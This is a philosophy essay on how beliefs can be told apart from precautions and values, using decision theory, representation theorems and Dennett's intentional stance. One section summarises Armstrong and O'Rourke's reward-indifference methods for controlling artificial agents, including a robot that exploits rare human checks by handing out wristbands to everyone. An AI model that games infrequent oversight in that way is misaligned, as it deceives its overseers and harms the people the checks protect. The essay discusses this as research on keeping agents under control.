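The less an agent would lose by preparing for an event that doesn't happen, the less confidence they need to justify preparing. By Friedman's rule for risky options, an option that is better by G if p is true and worse by L if p is false is worth taking when the odds in favour of p exceed L/G. If all the options are equally good when p is false, L is 0 and any credence above zero is enough, so an agent who gives p one chance in a billion acts as if certain of it.

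The agentic notion does not quite ascribe a belief in this limiting case. It requires that the agent would choose differently if certain that p was false, but if the acts would then be equally good, she might choose either. A tiny cost is enough to meet the requirement. Suppose moving costs Ines only 0.0001, so that she should move at any credence above 0.0000001, and her credence that the dam will fail is one in a million. She moves, as she would if she were certain that the dam would fail. If she were certain that it would hold, she would stay to save the 0.0001. The agentic notion therefore implies that she believes the dam will fail.

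It also leads to a worse version of the lottery paradox. Suppose a fair lottery has 1000 tickets, each ticket costs 1, and the winning one pays 10,000. Buying any given ticket has an expected utility of 10,000/1000 − 1 = 9, so someone who cares only about the money buys them all. They buy ticket 1, as they would if they were certain it would win, and they wouldn't buy it if they were certain it would lose. The same is true of every other ticket. If the agentic notion applies to each purchase, this person believes of each of the 1000 tickets that it will win. Any two of these beliefs contradict each other, whereas on the threshold view it took a large number of beliefs to produce a contradiction.

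#### James's climber

In *The Will to Believe*, William James imagines that he is climbing in the Alps and has got himself into a position he can escape only by "a terrible leap". He has never made such a jump and has no evidence that he can. If he feels hope and confidence, they steady his feet and he gets across. If he feels only fear and mistrust, he hesitates until he is exhausted and trembling, jumps in a moment of despair, and falls.

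The decision to jump is close to the limiting case. If the climber can't clear the gap, he will die whether he jumps or stays, so jumping makes a difference only if he can clear it. He should therefore jump even if he gives himself only a 0.05 chance. An observer could not tell from the jump whether he was confident or desperate.

James is more interested in how the climber's attitude affects his chances. If confident climbers make the leap 80% of the time and frightened ones 30%, a climber's belief that he will make it helps to make it true. James concludes that in such a case it is wise to believe what one desires. He limits this to facts that depend partly on what the believer does. Personal preference, he says, should play no part in beliefs about the movements of the stars or the events of the past. The same limit applies to Ines's belief about the dam, since it will hold or fail whatever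 she thinks.

The climber also probably doesn't need to be sure of success. On Pettit's account of hope, which resembles his account of precaution, people whose confidence is so low that they might lose heart can act as if what they want will happen, or has a good chance of happening, without raising their credence. Salamon reports that after practising difficult games for about 20 hours, she could try fully to win while knowing that she probably wouldn't. *conviction without self deception*, an online essay, describes two swimmers about to start a ten-person race. One knows that they have a 17% chance of winning, and the other has ignored the odds and is certain of victory. If Salamon's experience is typical, the first swimmer could learn to swim as hard as the second. But hers is only one person's report, and James may be right about many climbers.

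James also wrote that "there is some believing tendency wherever there is willingness to act at all". One of his examples shows how weak that tendency can be. A chemist who suspects that some wallpaper contains arsenic tests a piece of it. The test suggests that the chemist takes the possibility of arsenic seriously but has not yet made up their mind, since a chemist who was already certain would not need to test it.

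#### Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that people who are unsure whether God exists should bet on it by living religiously. A religious life requires a finite sacrifice, and if God exists it may bring an infinite reward. The credence needed to justify the sacrifice is its size divided by a quantity that includes the reward, so the credence needed approaches zero as the reward grows without limit. On Pascal's assumptions, then, any credence above zero is enough, even though someone who is wrong does lose something, unlike in the limiting case.

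Pascal expected some readers to accept this reasoning and still be unable to believe. He advised them to begin by acting like believers, taking holy water and having masses said, and said that belief would follow. This advice makes sense only if someone can act as if God exists before believing that he does.

James describes the religious believers of his own time in terms that suit the agentic notion better. They can always doubt their creed, but they think the odds in its favour are strong enough to justify "acting all along on the assumption of its truth". Unlike Pascal's beginner, they are persuaded by the odds themselves. Someone who goes to mass because of an infinite prize and a credence of one in a million is in a more extreme version of Ines's position.

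### Acting as if something were impossible

Stakes can also lead an agent to ignore something it considers likely. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for ways to control artificial agents by adjusting their rewards, the numbers the agents act to maximise. Among other things, they wanted to make an agent behave as if a certain event, Z, could never happen, which they call effective disbelief.

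They illustrate the idea with a coin. An agent certain that the coin would land tails would bet on tails at any odds. An agent that thought heads quite possible would do the same if its reward were fixed whenever the coin landed heads, because losing the bet would not change its reward.

The general result takes only a few steps. Let q be the agent's credence in Z and k the fixed reward it gets if Z happens. Let R(π) be the reward it can expect from a plan π if Z doesn't happen. The expected reward from the plan is then

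qk + (1 − q)R(π).

The choice of plan affects only R(π), so as long as q is below 1, the best plan is the one with the highest R(π). An agent certain that Z would never happen would choose that plan too. The two agents behave alike whether q is 0.01 or 0.99. This is the limiting case again, where p is the proposition that Z won't happen and no act makes any difference if p is false.

The derivation assumes that the agent can't affect how likely Z is. If the agent could, and k were large, it would try to bring Z about. An agent that thought Z impossible would have no reason to do that.

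Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the method to a robot at a concert venue. The robot gives wristbands to people who may drink alcohol, and later works at the bar. Half of the people are under age, and the robot judges this correctly from their looks only two times in three. It gains 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It loses 1 for asking to see someone's ID, and 1 if a human check finds that it got a person's wristband wrong. Humans check only 1% of the time. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns it 0.99 per person on average. Giving them only to people who look old enough would earn about 0.5.

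The designers could fix this by making the reward zero whenever no human checks. The robot then does best by giving wristbands and drinks only to people it judges to be old enough. It acts as if a human will always check, although it still puts the probability of a check at 0.01. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the robot "believes" a human will always check, and the quotation marks are justified. If the designers restored the original rewards, the robot would go back to giving everyone a wristband, without having learned anything about how often humans check.

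The same thing can happen to people. Suppose a flood would leave Ines equally badly off whatever she had done beforehand. Even if she thought the dam had a 0.9 chance of failing, she would plan only for the case where it holds, and might repaint the house. Her neighbours might wrongly say she was in denial.

### Telling precaution from belief

Someone who believes the dam will fail and someone who is only taking precautions may pack the same boxes, but they should differ in other ways. The table compares Ines and Bruno, whose credence in failure is 0.6, with a person who is certain that the dam will fail.

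| Test | Certain of failure | Ines | Bruno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price they would pay for a ticket worth 1 if the dam fails | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Would pay 5 for something worth 10 if the dam holds and nothing if it fails | no | yes | no |
| Which would surprise them more | the dam's holding | a flood | the dam's holding, slightly |
| Expect next summer's boat race on the reservoir to go ahead | no | yes | probably not |
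| Loss above which they would move, at a cost of 20 | 20 | 200 | about 33 |

A small side bet is useful because little else depends on it. Ines will pay only 0.1 for the ticket and Bruno will pay 0.6, which is the opposite of what their decisions about where to live would suggest. But side bets can mislead if a flood would change how much the winnings are worth to them.

Hedging against the other outcome is a weaker test. Suppose Ines can pay 5 units to keep her allotment in the valley for another year, and it is worth 10 to her if the dam holds. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so she pays, which shows that she doesn't treat the valley as lost. Bruno, who would value the same allotment at only 4, might hedge the other way by carrying his photographs to the attic, if this takes 1 unit of effort and would save him 3 in a flood. But people also hedge against things they believe won't happen,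 as the car owner did by insuring against theft, so hedging shows only that someone isn't certain.

Surprise is a useful test of belief because people don't choose it to suit their stakes. Ines has much to fear from a flood, but one would still surprise her, while Bruno would be only mildly surprised whether or not a flood came. The test is imperfect, because someone who has pictured a flood every night for a month may be less surprised by one than their credence would suggest.

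The best test of outright belief is probably whether someone reasons from the proposition on questions unrelated to their plan. The questions have to be unrelated because taking precautions involves inference too. Ines may reason that if the water reaches the ground floor, it will ruin the piano. Salamon says that a baker whose investment assumes at least 200 visitors a day should also have a consistent picture of how long the queues will be. Both could be reasoning from a premise adopted for the project. But if a friend asks Ines whether to train for next summer's boat race on the reservoir, she says yes. Someone who believed the dam would fail would say that there will be no reservoir. This test also fits Pettit's practical kind of belief, which requires a disposition to reason in the right pattern as well as to act.

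Making the stakes equal shows most clearly the difference in confidence between Ines and Bruno that their original stakes hid. If both stood to lose 100, Ines's expected loss from staying would be 10 and Bruno's would be 60. Moving still costs 20, so Bruno, who is more confident that a flood will come, would leave and Ines would stay. Someone using this test could mistake a resolution of the kind Pettit describes for a belief, since a person who had resolved to plan for a flood might carry on for a while after the stakes fell. A side bet would help to distinguish a resolution from a belief.

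Three of these tests concern choices Ines would make, and the advice she gives her friend is also conduct, so a defender of the agentic notion can't dismiss the tests as appeals to something hidden in her head. Apart from the move and the preparations for it, Ines behaves like someone who believes that the dam will probably hold. So she isn't much like Daniel, the egalitarian whom Schwitzgebel treats as an in-between case because he has many of the dispositions that go with his professed belief.

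## Whether choices can separate beliefs from values

Ines and Bruno could each buy a ticket that pays a prize if the dam fails. The price they would pay shows how likely they think a flood is only if the prize would be worth as much to them after a flood as on any other day. The agentic notion has the same problem more generally, because the stakes depend on what a person values. An observer who knows neither a person's beliefs nor their values has to work out both from the same choices.

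### Ramsey's method

In 1926, Ramsey found a way to use a person's choices to separate their beliefs from their values. As *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains, he first looks for an "ethically neutral" proposition, meaning one the person doesn't care about in itself, that they consider as likely to be true as false. He uses it to measure how much the person wants various things, and then uses those measurements to work out their credences in other propositions.

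Suppose Mira would rather spend a week in Rome than at home, and doesn't care whether tomorrow's first bus carries an odd or an even number of passengers. We offer her two gambles. In one, she goes to Rome if the number is even and stays at home if it is odd. In the other, she stays at home if it is even and goes to Rome if it is odd. Write r and h for her utilities for Rome and home, and c for her credence that the number is even. If she is indifferent between the gambles, then

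cr + (1 − c)h = ch + (1 − c)r,

which simplifies to (2c − 1)(r − h) = 0. Since r and h differ, c must be 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives the same derivation. It doesn't require us to know how much Mira prefers Rome, only that she does. It does require the number of passengers to be neutral, because if she were hoping for an even number, that hope would affect the value of both gambles.

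We can now measure Mira's utilities. Let Rome be worth 1 and home 0. If she is indifferent between a certain week in Paris and an even gamble between Rome and home, Paris is worth 0.5. If she is indifferent between a certain week in Wales and an even gamble between Paris and home, Wales is worth 0.25. We can keep halving the intervals for as long as she is willing to continue.

Her other credences follow. Suppose she is indifferent between a week in Wales and a gamble that sends her to Rome if the trains go on strike and leaves her at home if they don't. Her credence in a strike is then 0.25. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, calls the general rule the betting formula:

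credence = (utility of the bet − utility of losing) / (utility of winning − utility of losing).

### Savage's theorem

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a more general result. He began with a person's preferences among acts, where an act can attach any outcome to any state. If these preferences meet certain conditions, there is exactly one set of credences that, together with a utility for each outcome, represents the person as always preferring the act with the higher expected utility. The utilities are also unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. Philosophers call results of this kind representation theorems.

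Savage needed some of the same conditions as Ramsey, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another of Savage's conditions is the sure-thing principle, which is that if two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome should not affect which act the person prefers. Savage also required that the prize not affect which of two events someone would rather bet on, and that the set of states can be divided into pieces as improbable as we like.

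Coin tosses can help measure Ines's credence that the dam will fail. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1024 equally likely sequences. Suppose she would rather win $10 if the dam fails than win $10 if one of 102 chosen sequences comes up, but would prefer the coin bet if it covered 103 sequences. Her credence then appears to lie between 102/1024 and 103/1024, or about 0.0996 and 0.1006. More tosses would narrow the range.

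### When a prize is worth more in one state

This reasoning assumes that prizes are worth the same in every state. Ines's preference for one bet over another shows which event she thinks more likely only if $10 is worth as much to her whichever event occurs. Economists call a person's utility state-dependent when they value the same prize differently in different states. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that the standard theorems can't correctly represent people with state-dependent utilities, and that we arguably have such utilities ourselves.

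The problem is easy to show with two states. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in each, and a given prize has the same utility in both. We can instead describe them as having credences of 0.8 and 0.2, provided that we also multiply their utilities in the first state by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and in the second by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If an act has a utility of x in the first state and y in the second, its expected utility on the new description is

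0.8 × 0.625x + 0.2 × 2.5y = 0.5x + 0.5y,

exactly as before. An act worth 10 and 4 has an expected utility of 7 on both descriptions, and one worth 6 and 6 has an expected utility of 6 on both. Since the two descriptions agree about every act, no choice among acts could ever favour one of them.

Savage's conditions don't rule out the second description. Multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number leaves the order of prizes in that state unchanged, so the person's preferences still meet every condition. The credences in Savage's theorem are unique only because the theorem is restricted to descriptions that give each prize the same utility in every state. The person's preferences can't show whether such a description is true.

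For Ines, it may well not be. After a flood she would have to find a new home, so an extra dollar might be worth three times as much to her as it would if the dam held. Suppose a ticket costs x dollars and pays $1 if the dam fails. Its expected utility, measured in dollars as she values them when the dam holds, is

0.1 × 3(1 − x) − 0.9x = 0.3 − 1.2x.

She should therefore pay up to 25 cents. An observer who assumed that a dollar was always worth the same to her would conclude that her credence was 0.25, when it is 0.1. If a dollar were worth 13.5 times as much to her after a flood, she would pay up to 60 cents. Bruno, whose credence is 0.6, would also pay up to 60 cents if a dollar were worth the same to him with or without a flood, so the side bet would no longer distinguish them.

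State-dependent utility can also make someone seem more confident of a good outcome than they are. In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann described to Savage a man whose beloved wife needs a dangerous operation. The man might think she has at most an even chance of surviving and still prefer betting on her survival to betting on a coin toss, because money would mean little to him if she died.

Ramsey's method can handle this in principle. If we describe outcomes fully enough, "a dollar after a flood" and "a dollar in a dry valley" are different outcomes, and each can have its own utility. To compare them, we could ask Ines to choose between gambles in which the number of passengers on the bus determines both whether her valley floods and how much money she has afterwards. But she knows that nobody can make a flood depend on the number of passengers on a bus. Some of Savage's acts are even stranger,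 because they leave the valley dry if the dam fails.

We could ask Ines to imagine such options, but we would then rely on what she says about them rather than on anything she could choose. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, likewise argues that the theorems represent choices in a problematic way and give no good reason to think that choices determine beliefs and desires. In Elliott's model, a typical person is not disposed to choose an option they consider impossible.

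### Changing probability and desirability together

Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that avoids impossible acts. In it, everything a person cares about, including their own acts, is a proposition with both a probability and a desirability. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. A person ranks propositions as they would rank pieces of news, and does whatever they would most like to learn they were doing.

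The cost is that preferences no longer determine a unique set of credences, even when they meet all of the theory's conditions. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out exactly how much freedom remains. Let P be a person's credences and U their desirabilities. We can replace them with

P′(X) = P(X) × (cU(X) + d)

U′(X) = (aU(X) + b) / (cU(X) + d)

without changing the order of any two propositions. The numbers a, b, c and d must meet three conditions: ad − bc is greater than 0, cU(X) + d is greater than 0 for every proposition X with a probability above 0, and cU(T) + d is 1, where T is a proposition that is certainly true. The first two make U′ rise whenever U rises, so the ranking stays the same. The third makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

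Petra, who also lives below the dam, considers four things that might happen next year. She gives each a credence of 0.25, and their average desirability is 0. The table shows the result of setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.2 and d = 1.

| What might happen | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam holds, good harvest | 0.25 | 2 | 0.35 | 1.43 |
| Dam holds, poor harvest | 0.25 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
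| Dam fails, little damage | 0.25 | −1 | 0.20 | −1.25 |
| Dam fails, great damage | 0.25 | −2 | 0.15 | −3.33 |

Less specific news is also ranked in the same order. Learning only that the dam will hold has a desirability of 1.5 on the original numbers and about 1.15 on the new ones. Learning only that the worst won't happen is less desirable in both cases, at about 0.67 and 0.59. Yet Petra's credence that the dam will hold has risen from 0.5 to 0.65.

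Because Petra's desirabilities run from −2 to 2, the second condition requires c to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Her credence that the dam will hold can then take any value strictly between 0.125 and 0.875. Her preferences thus rule out credences outside that range, but they leave open whether she thinks the dam will probably hold. If a person's desirabilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, any c other than 0 would make some probability negative, so only one set of credences would fit their preferences. But it is hard to see how anyone's choices could show that their desirabilities had no limits.

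If two propositions are equally desirable, the transformation multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so the ratio between them always stays fixed. The dam's holding is far more desirable than its failing, so we shouldn't expect their probability ratio to stay fixed.

### April and Autumn

*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, an online forum post, gives a simpler example. Two billionaires, April and Autumn, both fund the Against Malaria Foundation. They think that research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, has a 0.001% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. So the research is worth 100,000 lives in expectation, which is less than their money could do against malaria.

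Later, both switch to funding alignment. April now thinks the research has a 10% chance of working. Autumn still puts the chance at 0.001%, but moral arguments about the importance of the distant future have persuaded her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. The expected value is 1 billion lives for both of them, so they make the same funding decisions. An observer couldn't tell from the donations alone that April changed her mind about the facts and Autumn about values.

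April and Autumn are easier to tell apart if we can offer them other choices. April should pay far more than Autumn for a ticket that pays $1 if the research works, as long as the dollar would be worth about the same to them either way. New evidence might also help. The post describes the founder of a startup with a 10% chance of making $9 billion, who would feel more comfortable thinking of it as a 90% chance of making $1 billion. The expected profit is $0.9 billion either way. But suppose the founder gets evidence that is twice as likely if the startup will succeed. The 10% should rise to about 18%, which raises the expected profit to about $1.64 billion. The 90% should rise only to about 95%, and it would have to reach 164%, which is impossible, to give the same expected profit.

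We could do the same with April and Autumn by supposing they read a report that is 100 times as likely to appear if the research will work as if it won't. April's probability rises from 10% to about 92%, which makes the research worth about 9.2 billion lives to her. Autumn's rises from 0.001% to about 0.1%, which makes it worth about 100 billion lives to her. If another project were certain to do as much good as saving 20 billion lives, April would switch to it and Autumn would not.

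But this test relies on the assumption that caused the trouble for Savage. It works because the other project is worth the same whether or not alignment research would succeed. If we rescale all of a person's utilities in each state, new evidence makes no difference. Take the person whom we could describe as having credences of 0.5 and 0.5 or of 0.8 and 0.2, and suppose they get evidence that is four times as likely in the first state. On the first description, their credences become 0.8 and 0.2. On the second, they become 16/17 and 1/17. The expected utility of an act on the second description is then

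(16/17) × 0.625x + (1/17) × 2.5y = (12.5/17) × (0.8x + 0.2y).

Every act's expected utility is 12.5/17 of what it is on the first description, so the person makes the same choices.

The philosopher David Lewis argued that even a person's whole history of evidence and choices would fit radically different sets of beliefs and desires. Elliott illustrates this with three possible worlds. We can suppose they differ only in what happens in a galaxy so distant that it never affects what the person sees or does. A reasonable interpretation gives the worlds credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values of 3, 6 and 9. A twisted one gives them credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and values of 7, 7 and 5. Both interpretations have a total credence of 0.6 and a credence-weighted average value of 7, so both fit all the evidence the person will ever have and everything they will ever do.

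### Defining credence by preference

Meacham and Weisberg argue against the view that a person's credences simply are whatever Savage's theorem yields. On that view, there are no facts about credences beyond what the person's choices reveal, so it makes no sense to ask whether the theorem has found the right ones. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, similarly says that nothing in the theorems indicates that the probabilities constructed from someone's preferences must be that person's degrees of belief.

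Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still yields his old credences and utilities, which no longer describe his state of mind. Someone who defines credence by preference would say the story is impossible. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection needs an extra assumption, which can be either a claim about how people's minds work or a definition.

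If it is a claim about people's minds, the evidence is against it. Many people would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2295 computer. Experiments have also found that people's preferences often violate Savage's conditions. The claim might apply only to people whose preferences do meet the conditions, but we know of none, and some such people could have state-dependent utilities. If it is a definition, we need a reason to think that the newly defined quantities are what we meant by confidence and desire. Advising people to maximise expected utility would also be pointless, because anyone who had credences in this sense would already be doing so.

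Some parts of this argument are more damaging than others. Elliott observes that most rivals of expected utility theory keep its basic structure and include something close to the betting formula. Even if people don't follow the formula exactly, the way confidence affects how strongly they prefer a bet could still be central to what confidence is.

Lyle Zynda drew a different lesson from the theorems. They show that only one *probability* function fits a person's preferences in the standard way, but other functions fit if we also change the rule that connects them to choice. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of a function that replaces each credence p with 1/(1 − p) − 2, so that 0 becomes −1, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 8. These numbers are not probabilities, but they rank propositions in the same order. Zynda concluded that only the features shared by all such functions are real. On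 his view, it can be a fact that Ines thinks the dam is more likely to hold than to fail, but not that she thinks it nine times as likely.

Meacham and Weisberg point out that, on Zynda's view, we couldn't say that one person is more confident of something than another. We couldn't say, for example, that Bruno is more confident than Ines that the dam will fail. They also note that you hardly have to think before betting on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush's being an alien, but would have to think harder if the choice were between Bush's being an alien and Dick Cheney's being one. How much more likely you think one thing is than another seems to explain this, and Zynda's view leaves no room for such differences.

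#### The Zen monk

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) offer a counterexample to any definition of credence in terms of preference. They imagine a Zen monk who believes that the mountain across the valley is Everest, not K2, but who is indifferent among all things, so he would never rather take a bet than refuse it. If such a monk is even conceivable, they argue, having a credence can't consist in having preferences.

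Elliott accepts that the monk example refutes the view that a person's credences reduce to their preferences at the time, but doubts that many people have held it. Insisting that the monk must have *some* preferences, such as not being kicked in the shins, doesn't help, because similar examples raise the same worry.

Functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, have a better reply. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares credence and utility to mass and force, which Newton defined only by stating laws about them. In the version of functionalism that Elliott takes from Lewis, a state is defined by its role in typical people. The monk can therefore be confident that he is looking at Everest if he is in the state that leads people with ordinary desires to bet on it. For much the same reason, a paralysed person can want to stand up.

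I think this is a good answer to the monk, and it keeps the connection between credence and choice. But it no longer lets us infer a particular person's credences from their choices. We have to know which state they are in. Lewis thought that even the facts about typical people's evidence and choices would leave too many possible answers unless we limited which beliefs and desires people can have.

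### Agents who make mistakes

So far, everyone except Holmes after his injury has done what is best given their beliefs and values. Real people sometimes give in to temptation, misjudge risks and forget things, so an observer has to decide which of their choices were mistakes.

*Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from values by looking at choices. It explains an agent's policy, which specifies what the agent would do in every situation, in terms of a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what the agent wants, and the planner turns this into action, with any biases and errors the agent has. Any reward function fits any policy if we choose a suitable planner. Someone who loses at chess might have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted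 to lose and chosen moves that achieved it.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour, as scientists would, is not enough to find the true one, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. For example, the agent might be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what its policy specifies. It might want nothing and follow the policy anyway. Or it might be perfectly irrational, always doing what is worst by its own standards, and want the opposite of what the perfectly rational agent wants. Describing any of these takes hardly more information than describing the policy itself. The true explanation of a human's behaviour probably takes much more, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes, and the policy doesn't contain that information.

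All three absurd explanations predict Ines's behaviour perfectly, including the one in which she is terrified of safety and has bungled every attempt to drown. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with preferences, but their result is also a problem for ascribing beliefs, since an agent's false beliefs are one source of its errors. They conclude that we can know what other people want only by making assumptions about them that we can't get from their behaviour or from favouring simple explanations. Most of us make such assumptions constantly, for instance when we take someone's regret as a sign that they made a mistake.

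### Ways to tell belief from value

The most obvious remedy is to vary the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, as researchers have begun to do with language models. We can infer little from a single choice, but if we could lower Ines's loss until she decided to stay, we could work out her credence of 0.1 from the loss at which she switched.

That calculation uses her utilities, though, and an observer can usually vary only things like money. Suppose again that a dollar is worth three times as much to Ines after a flood, and that moving costs $20. She will then move to avoid any loss above $80, because at $80 the expected loss from not moving, 0.1 × 3 × 80 = 24, equals the expected loss from moving, 0.1 × 3 × 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 24. An observer who divided 20 by 80 would get 0.25, the same wrong answer as in the ticket example. Varying the amounts separates her credence from the amount of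 money at stake, but not from how much more she values money in one state than in another.

We could offer a prize whose value to her doesn't depend on the dam, such as a donation to a hospital on another continent. This is probably the best an experimenter can do, but it still requires us to judge that she cares about the hospital equally in either case, and her choices alone can't confirm that.

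Another remedy is to restrict which utilities we consider plausible. Suppose Ines will pay 25 cents for the ticket, and we are sure only that a dollar would be worth between one and five times as much to her after a flood as it would if the dam held. Her credence in a flood must then lie between about 0.06 and 0.25. We don't know the exact number, but we know she thinks the dam will probably hold. A credence of 0.9 would fit the same price only if a dollar were worth 27 times as much to her if the dam held, which is hard to believe of someone who would need a new house after a flood.

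Lewis's solution was of this kind. He wanted to favour interpretations that give people attitudes reasonable for someone who has lived their life, a principle philosophers call charity. Charity easily rules out the interpretation that Ines longs to drown. It helps much less with April and Autumn, because both are reasonable. Thoughtful people disagree about how likely alignment research is to work and how much the distant future matters.

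In April and Autumn's case, it is better to look beyond their choices. The forum post also concludes that we need information besides behaviour to tell a change in values from a change in beliefs. If April had just read a technical report on alignment and Autumn a book on obligations to future generations, we would have a good idea of what each had changed her mind about. Emotions can help too. David Christensen stresses that beliefs are connected with fear and anger as well as with preference, although Meacham and Weisberg add that these emotions can also interfere with how beliefs affect action. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk.

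We can also ask people what they believe. What they say is behaviour too, and a determined sceptic could explain it by a strange desire to mislead. But if we have reason to think that Ines is candid and knows her own mind, we can learn something from her answer that we can't learn from her bets. Suppose she says that the dam has a 0.1 chance of failing and pays 25 cents for the ticket. Her stated odds are 1 to 9 and her betting odds are 1 to 3, so a dollar must be worth three times as much to her after a flood.

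## The intentional stance: belief as a pattern that predicts

People can't work out each other's beliefs and values from their choices alone, yet they mostly predict each other well. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, bases a theory of belief on that success. On this theory, people have beliefs if others can reliably predict their behaviour by assuming that they believe and want roughly what they ought to.

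### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways of predicting a chess-playing computer's next move. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics to trace the effects of the input through the machine. This would work in principle but take an enormous amount of work. From the design stance, we assume that the machine works as designed and work out the move from its program. From the intentional stance, we assume that the design is also good, and ask which move would be most rational for a player with the computer's goals and information.

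Even in 1971 the best chess computers were too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent had to use the intentional stance. The same person might use the design stance to improve the program and the physical stance to repair the machine.

Each of these shortcuts can give a wrong prediction. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring from how it is set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction will fail if someone has pumped the clock full of liquid helium. A prediction from the intentional stance can also fail because the chess program works as designed but plays badly.

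To use the intentional stance, we treat something as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's main rule for beliefs is to ascribe all the truths that are relevant to the agent's interests and that its experience has made available. People don't normally know the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers in a room, though they could easily find out, because it doesn't matter to them. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as that the agent trusted a clever and apparently honest friend who was mistaken. For desires, we start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and add whatever the agent believes will help it get them.

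We also start by assuming perfect rationality, and lower our estimate if we have to. When someone does something unexpected, we usually suspect that they lacked some information or wanted something else before we question their rationality.

The method works even on very simple things such as a thermostat, which we can describe as turning off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough. Dennett says that to really believe a proposition is just to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. This is a version of the constitution claim, on which believing consists in a pattern of conduct.

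### Why the pattern is real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses a picture of 900 dots to respond to the worry that beliefs are convenient fictions if they are part of a method of prediction. The picture has ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which produces five black bars. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing any dots of the wrong colour is much shorter when there are few such dots. Identifying a dot takes ten bits, so twenty wrong dots add only about 200 bits. But if enough dots are wrong, the description is no shorter than the full list.

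For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, even if no one has thought of that description. The description may leave out some details. Someone who bets on the next dot by assuming that the bars will continue can get rich despite occasional mistakes.

Beliefs are patterns of this kind in what people do. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. In principle, a grid of about ten trillion cells could contain a computer that plays chess. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out the best move for white, perhaps in our heads. Every cell follows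 the rule throughout, but someone who looked only at the cells would miss the game of chess.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs could be real only if the brain contained matching structures, written in a language of thought. Dennett considers this a reasonable hypothesis, but points out that although we know behaviour follows the pattern, it is a further question whether a similar pattern inside the brain produces that behaviour.

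Dennett starts another picture with black dots scattered thickly around five centres and more thinly between them. A program repeatedly picks three dots in a column at random and gives all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars appear, although the program contains no instruction to draw bars. Similarly, people's behaviour might fit tidy beliefs even if the processes behind it are untidy. Birds' wings likewise conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

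Language can make beliefs look more like sentences than they are. Someone who orders baked beans would be baffled if the waiter asked how many, and Dennett thinks people often have to state their convictions more precisely than they hold them. If a neighbour demands a yes or no answer from Ines about whether she believes the dam will fail, her answer may be more definite than her state of mind.

### Davidson, Lewis and charity

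Donald Davidson and David Lewis also held that an interpreter must work out a person's attitudes jointly. Davidson began with speech. In one of his examples, a companion watches a ketch sail past and admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts, in slightly different positions. The companion may have misjudged the boat, or may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If the companion had a clear view and good eyesight, the second is more likely. Davidson held that we should interpret people as consistent and mostly right, a policy he called charity, because we can make sense of their mistakes only against a background of agreement. He also argued that only creatures with a language have beliefs, which would rule out the thermostat.

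In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and want to know what he believes, desires and means. Two of Lewis's requirements are that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and that his attitudes should suit the life he has led, which is Lewis's version of charity. Lewis also thought that beliefs were inner states with typical causes and effects, so he says more than Dennett does about what must go on inside a believer.

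Charity helps an interpreter choose when behaviour fits many pairs of beliefs and desires. Ines moved uphill at a cost of 20, so her credence in a flood multiplied by what she would lose in one must be more than 20. A credence of 0.1 with a loss of 1000 fits, but so does a credence of 0.9 with a loss of 25. Suppose she has read a competent inspection report that gives the dam a 0.1 chance of failing, and has no other relevant evidence. A charitable interpreter would then ascribe to her a credence of about 0.1, so she must stand to lose more than 200. It would be ordinary for her to care that much if her house and business are both in the valley.

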